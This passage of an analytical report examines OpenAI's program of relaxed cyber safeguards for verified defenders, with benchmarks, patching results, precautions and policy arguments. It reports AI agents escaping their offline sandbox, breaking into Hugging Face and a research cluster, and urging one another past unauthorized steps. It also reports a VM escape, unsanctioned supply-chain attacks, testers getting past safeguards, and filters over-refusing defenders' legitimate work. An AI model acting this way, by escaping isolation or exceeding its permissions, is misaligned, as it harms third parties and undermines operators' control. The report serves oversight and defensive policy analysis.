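| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Search a codebase containing a known flaw, demonstrate what it found and write a report | Sol did best |
| Severity of new flaws | Find flaws in current open-source software, demonstrate their greatest possible impact and describe them accurately | GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol with Blue |

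On ExploitBench, a turn is one step in which the model acts and receives the result. Sol solved the tasks with fewer tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so the 300-turn limit may have stopped some of its attempts too early. This would explain why the gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns, although OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

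Sol succeeded in this exploit-writing contest, yet under Blue it completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test of refusals. Whether it refuses therefore seems to depend heavily on how someone presents the task. It may treat a contained exercise as safer than a bare request for an attack tool.

In the report-writing test, OpenAI gave the models an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities. They earned points for severe flaws that someone could act on, working demonstrations and good reports. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean it found fewer flaws. The missing detail would still matter to the appointment company, whose engineer has to use the report to repair the software.

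The severity test also gave points for calibration, meaning how well a model's description of a flaw matched the real danger. If a model calls everything critical, a team may fix minor flaws before dangerous ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber's win suggests that Sol is worse at assessing new flaws, which matters for triage. However, the models also earned points for demonstrating the worst possible damage, which is closer to the work OpenAI assigns to Red.

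ExploitGym gives the models more information about each flaw than ExploitBench does and has fewer defenses turned on. SiliconANGLE described GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on ExploitGym as slight. The Next Web concluded from the mixed results that the specialized model is better at narrow offensive tasks but not at every related task. That conclusion is fair and supports OpenAI's advice that most defenders start with Blue.

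All four tests compare models, so they measure capability rather than what Blue adds to standard access. Measuring Blue's effect would require testing Sol on the same malware samples, incident records and patches with Daybreak off and then on. OpenAI compared the two settings on proof-of-concept exploits, where Blue made a large difference, but hasn't published a similar comparison for the six defensive uses. The August results also predate GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber.

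First-hand accounts add little. People who have had Blue have mostly written publicly about gaining or losing access. The August testimonials from SpecterOps and Cisco don't describe work done with Blue. The SentinelLABS trial is more informative because it includes the model's failures, but it doesn't isolate Blue.

### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits, has produced the largest public set of results from Daybreak. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, using OpenAI's models to look for flaws and help write patches. Each project's maintainers decide which patches to accept. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week covered 19 projects, including the programming languages Python and Go and the data-transfer tool cURL.

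By 1 November 2026, OpenAI had reported these totals:

- 65 open-source projects under review
- 1,885 findings
- 661 patches
- 458 patches accepted by maintainers

Maintainers had therefore accepted about 69% of the patches. The others weren't necessarily rejected, because volunteers can take a long time to review a patch. There were about 24% as many accepted patches as findings, though one patch can fix several flaws.

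Four days later, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gave slightly higher counts of 72 projects, 2,055 findings, 679 patches and 472 acceptances. It listed the remaining 207 patches as open and 1,376 findings as confirmed but unpatched. Two-thirds of the reported flaws had no patch yet, even with professional engineers and advanced models working on them. This fits OpenAI's argument that repair is now a bigger bottleneck than discovery.

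These results can't be credited to Blue alone. The project began seven weeks before Blue existed, and its engineers have used the specialized cyber models. One maintainer said such a model found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had already been through a security audit and many AI reviews.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the engineers manually reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produce many false positives. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. Another maintainer wrote that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are wrong about what the project is supposed to protect against. For example, a report might call an administrator's ability to delete files a vulnerability, when deleting files is part of the administrator's job. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish,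 and they are overwhelmingly favorable, but this complaint shows why access to a capable model doesn't replace someone who knows the software.

### Precautions OpenAI recommends

An agent that can demonstrate an attack on a copy of the appointment software could also run it on the live version. OpenAI recommends isolating security work from live systems and the open internet, and regularly testing whether that isolation works. The copy should contain invented patients and no passwords that work elsewhere. In its own sprint, OpenAI created a fresh environment for each run and discarded it afterward, so one test couldn't affect the next.

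Virtual machines, the simulated computers that people often use to contain risky software, can fail to contain a model. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one, and it did so three times. In the last escape, it found three zero-days on its own and combined them into a working exploit. Because Trail of Bits asked for the escapes, the result doesn't show that an agent would break out during ordinary work. The test also didn't involve Blue, but Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the shorter ExploitBench test, so Blue users shouldn't rely on a virtual machine alone.

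Limiting network access is another barrier. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets its own Codex agents connect to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. An agent repairing the appointment software might need to download a standard component, but it has no reason to contact a hospital.

OpenAI also tells customers to specify which systems the agent may access and what it may do there. Codex permission settings can enforce these limits. This is safer than relying only on a written instruction such as "test the copy, not the live system", because an agent that misunderstands the instruction still can't use a password it doesn't have.

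For actions within that scope, OpenAI encourages Codex customers to switch from full-access mode to auto-review, which checks actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. Local scans with the command-line version of Codex Security don't pause for approval, and they run with the permissions of the person who starts them. OpenAI advises users to remove unrelated credentials before scanning and to keep the reports private, since they may include source code and details of unfixed flaws.

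An engineer still decides whether to apply a patch, and should inspect both the finding and the proposed change, then verify the result. During its sprint, OpenAI started with small batches and human review, and removed manual steps only as results improved. It decided separately how much work the agents could do and what they could change. The appointment company could likewise let an agent investigate a hundred reports overnight but require an engineer's approval before any patch reaches a hospital.

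## Is it sound to relax safeguards for verified users?

OpenAI's August case for Blue was that trusted defenders need capable AI before attackers use it on a large scale. To control the extra risk, OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. It didn't set the argument out step by step, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The content of a request often can't show whether a defender or an attacker sent it.
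2. Knowing who sent the request, and being able to hold that person responsible, adds useful information.
3. Wider access helps defenders more than attackers.
4. The remaining safeguards contain the risk that is left.

### What the content of a request can't show

A filter that checks only the text of a question can't distinguish a hospital analyst asking about a malicious script from the script's author asking the same thing. Context is of limited help, because a criminal can also claim to work for a hospital and paste in a forged letter of authorization.

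Much defensive work never runs into this problem because standard access already allows it. An analyst who wants to understand a firewall rule gains nothing from Blue. Some other requests reveal the sender's intent, such as one for help extorting a named company. The premise therefore matters for the requests in between, which involve working exploits, live malware or a detailed route through someone's network. Judging by Sol's proof-of-concept results, the filters block a lot of this work, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of a typical defender's day such work takes up.

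OpenAI also partly controls how many requests are in this group. It deliberately started with strict filters for GPT-5.6 and promised in the July system card to keep reducing their effect on harmless users. As it removes mistaken blocks for everyone, fewer harmless requests will require Blue. The case for checking identity is strongest for requests whose text doesn't reveal the sender's intent, however carefully it is read.

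The July break-in at Hugging Face is one example of defenders managing without OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that the company's team had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access. TechCentral.ie reported that the attack highlighted the limitations of commercial American models for cyber work. This fits the complaints about refusals, but OpenAI didn't explain why Hugging Face had chosen open-source models, and a company built around sharing such models might have used them anyway.

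### What identity adds

Imperfect vetting can still be useful. OpenAI doesn't publish approval rates, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for Blue and 500 of them are attackers. If OpenAI approves 60% of the defenders and 3% of the attackers, it admits 5,700 defenders and 15 attackers. Attackers then make up about 0.3% of approved users, down from 5% of applicants, so a borderline request from an approved user is much more likely to be honest. But OpenAI has also turned away 3,800 defenders and given 15 attackers a model with fewer blocks.

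One objection is that criminals can steal an approved account. The physical security key protects well against stolen passwords and fake login pages, but less well once the analyst has signed in, because malware on the analyst's laptop might be able to use the open session. API keys are another weak point, since software has to store them and a thief can copy them. Limiting keys to a list of permitted network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for Red customers, would help, but OpenAI hasn't described the same default for Blue.

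People already sell unauthorized access to AI models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames cheaper attacks partly on "illegal API resellers". The agency didn't say any of them sold Daybreak access. A key with Blue enabled would presumably sell for more than an ordinary one, so OpenAI has good reason to make such keys hard to reuse.

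Insiders are harder to stop. OpenAI checks the hospital, but the hospital chooses which analysts may use Blue. A dishonest analyst has a real name, a real job and a valid login. Monitoring is the main protection, but it struggles with ambiguous requests, as any other filter does. It may still detect a change in behavior, such as an analyst who has studied malware for months and suddenly asks how to break into a bank's systems. Named accounts also help investigators afterward, if the hospital doesn't let people share them.

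Honest people can exceed their authority too. An analyst with permission to test the hospital's appointment system might follow a connection to a supplier's server and test that as well. OpenAI generally can't see where the analyst's permission ends. A legal attestation makes the customer responsible for staying within that permission and gives OpenAI grounds to act if they don't, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake.

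OpenAI can revoke access when it discovers abuse, which helps more against long attacks than short ones. The company expects serious attacks to be long, so losing access halfway through could ruin one. But someone who needs only a single exploit may have finished before anyone looks at the account. The threat of losing access should also be a stronger deterrent to a consultant with a career to protect than to a state-backed group that applied through a front company.

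Identity is therefore good evidence about a person but weak evidence about any particular task. This justifies treating approved users differently on ambiguous requests, but it would not justify trusting them with everything, which OpenAI does not do.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In the July card, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities was "currently a net positive" because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help. This difference favors defenders, because a flaw is worth repairing even if the model can't exploit it, while an attacker has to complete every step of an attack.

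Tests at the time supported OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Sol for days at a time against widely used, hardened software. Sol found promising flaws and could partly exploit some of them, but it didn't produce a complete working attack. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, none of them among the hardest.

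The argument was weaker for targets with poor protection. Before the launch, AISI tested Sol on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network with weak security. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complex, but a small clinic with no security staff may resemble the simulated network more than a hardened one.

OpenAI also wrote in July that defenders' opportunity might narrow as attack capabilities improved. Four weeks later, it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 39% for Astra, compared with 17% for Sol, although neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

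AISI's December test, Zero Energy, tested models on a hardened network. AISI spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. The network represented a fictional company with sensitive commercial research, and had separate corporate, management and research systems. A model started with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research area.

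| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that one GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. To succeed, the models formed theories about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks.

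*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several important limits of the result besides the disabled safeguards, the lack of active defenders and the setup error. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Unlike most company networks, the simulated one had no cloud services or real users. An attack lasting 15 hours would also give an alert security team time to respond. On the other hand, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and a larger budget or better tools might have improved the models' results.

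Even with these limits, OpenAI's July reasoning no longer works for the Astra models. It assumed that the models were unreliable at complete attacks on hardened targets, but in this test the Astra models succeeded every time they finished. The reasoning still fits Sol, Blue's original default, which failed the test. These results support Blue's narrower coverage of the Astra models.

A model that can break into a copy of the hospital's network can also show the hospital which weaknesses to repair. Who benefits then depends on who acts first. The attacker needs only one way in, while the hospital has to test each repair and install it without interrupting care. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated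 defenses struggle to keep up.

Events by late 2026 gave some support to both sides. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reported on 3 November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that the tools gave attackers no new capability and that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new.

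The NCSC also said that attackers were using cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI's approval, so refusing Blue to a hospital does nothing to stop those attackers. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder described this delay as a period in which defenders with the strongest closed models can act first.

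If the same delay applied to Sol, released on 9 July, comparable open-weight models would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, they would appear between January and April 2027. These dates could be too early, because AISI warned that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of spring 2026. But the pattern supports Blue, since withholding a model's abilities from defenders protects fewer people once attackers can download a similar model.

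Justifying Blue also requires a weaker claim than the one OpenAI made in July, which was about access for everyone. In the vetting example above, there were 380 approved defenders for each approved attacker. Blue would do more good than harm in that case if the average attacker caused less than 380 times as much additional harm as the average defender prevented. A stronger model increases both amounts, but not necessarily equally. A single attacker who uses Astra to shut down a power grid could cause more harm than thousands of well-written detection rules prevent.

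### How well the remaining safeguards contain the risk

AISI got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reported in the July card. The testers had more information about the safeguards than real attackers would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI's own automated search for weaknesses was more reassuring. In more than 700,000 hours of computing, the best general attack it found worked on 10.0% of test tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the same attack stopped working. This shows that OpenAI can fix weaknesses it knows about, but AISI's results are better evidence about the ones it hasn't found.

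Blue looks safer in one respect if determined attackers can get past the filters anyway, because removing some filters then helps them less than it seems to. The hospital analyst doesn't try to trick the model, so a mistaken block stops the analyst completely. A filter that only delays attackers isn't worth keeping if it also stops defenders, particularly approved users, who have already given OpenAI other reasons to trust them.

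But the same results weaken OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards left under Blue will contain misuse. Blue still blocks the most dangerous help, but AISI found ways around the safeguards when more of them were in place. Monitoring continues, but OpenAI's monitor missed about one in five harmful security cases in a difficult test. An attacker with Blue would also face fewer safeguards than one with standard access, and so have fewer chances to make a mistake that draws attention.

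Imperfect filters still have some value because they slow attackers down, and repeated attempts to get around them can lead to a ban. The harm from approving an attacker is therefore the difference between what that person can do with Blue and what they could do with the next best option, whether that is an open-weight model or patient use of an ordinary account. This difference is probably modest and shrinking for Sol, but it would be larger for Astra because attackers have fewer substitutes. The remaining risk for Sol is more accurately described as tolerable than as contained.

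### Harm by the AI agent itself

An AI agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. Checking the user's identity doesn't help with this, because the user may be who they claim to be and mean well.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when the company ran internal tests of several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they found flaws in an internal service, used it to reach the internet and exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

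Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and by the next day the company had connected the two events. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

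OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and attributes the agents' behavior partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked. They also influenced one another. In one case, an agent recognized that an action would be unauthorized and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead.

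A hospital using Blue is in a much safer position than OpenAI was. OpenAI had turned off the filters that protect its public products, assigned the agents offensive work and let some of them reason for an extremely long time. Blue keeps some filters, and most of its intended uses don't require an attack. However, the hospital could still unknowingly give an agent an impossible task. If a vulnerability report is wrong, an agent told to reproduce the flaw will never succeed, and it may look for another way to satisfy the request.

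Blue may make this kind of accident slightly more likely. A filter that blocks exploit code blocks it whether the user asked for it or the agent started writing it unprompted. Loosening the filter for a trusted analyst also loosens it for the analyst's agent, which no one has vetted.

Isolation and strict permissions are the best protection, as OpenAI advises, but its own isolation failed. The company has since announced stricter isolation and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases, the models got in through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

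Newer models don't necessarily behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, so they can spread far beyond the original target. GPT-6 Cyber's low rate of violations in OpenAI's own test suggests that training can reduce such behavior, but that model isn't available through Blue.

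### Who counts as a defender

In a comment on the break-in that OpenAI published with its July statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for solving AI safety openly and collaboratively, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open AI because its business is sharing models, and it had also just used open-source models to defend itself against OpenAI's models.

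Gated access favors defenders who are easy to verify. A large hospital can assign an administrator to handle the application and settings, while a clinic's part-time technician has to handle both alone. Defenders in unsupported regions can't get approval at all, but attackers there can download an open model or buy access illegally, so the restriction hinders defenders more than attackers.

OpenAI's subsidies and partner program are only partial solutions. The subsidies start in the United States, and a clinic that depends on a partner firm must accept its prices and priorities.

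Critics can also object to how much OpenAI decides by itself. It sets the filters, chooses which users get looser ones, reviews its own mistakes and sells the product. A researcher who criticizes the company has to trust that the criticism won't affect their application. There is no evidence that this has happened, but applicants see so little of how decisions are made that they couldn't easily tell.

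Someone still has to decide who gets access, so the objections are a better argument for reforming the approval process than for removing it. If OpenAI removed the restrictions for everyone, it could no longer keep out people it had good reason to distrust. A government licence would move the decision to a public body, but it could be slow and would raise the same questions about foreign applicants. More modestly, OpenAI could publish its approval and rejection rates by region and type of applicant, and let someone outside the company review disputed cases. Neither step would show an impostor how to pass the checks.

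### Two other approaches

Anthropic uses a similar division but gives each side its own product name. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

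Anthropic's use of separate names could prevent a common problem with Blue, whose customers can end up back on standard safeguards by forgetting to set a switch or by selecting a newer model. A hospital that chose Mythos would know which version it was using. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of accepting individuals, and it divides access more finely by putting the riskiest work in Red. Both companies still have to decide whom to trust, so the objections about stolen accounts, insiders and private gatekeepers also apply to Anthropic's approach.

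Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, changed the model itself by removing cyberattack material from its training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

Moonshot released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, on 4 November. A company that does this can't check users' identities, monitor their requests or take the model back, so it must build in any protection before release. Built-in protection treats everyone equally and requires no application. But it also denies the same knowledge to the hospital's malware analyst as to a criminal, and the test scores suggest that it doesn't deny them much.
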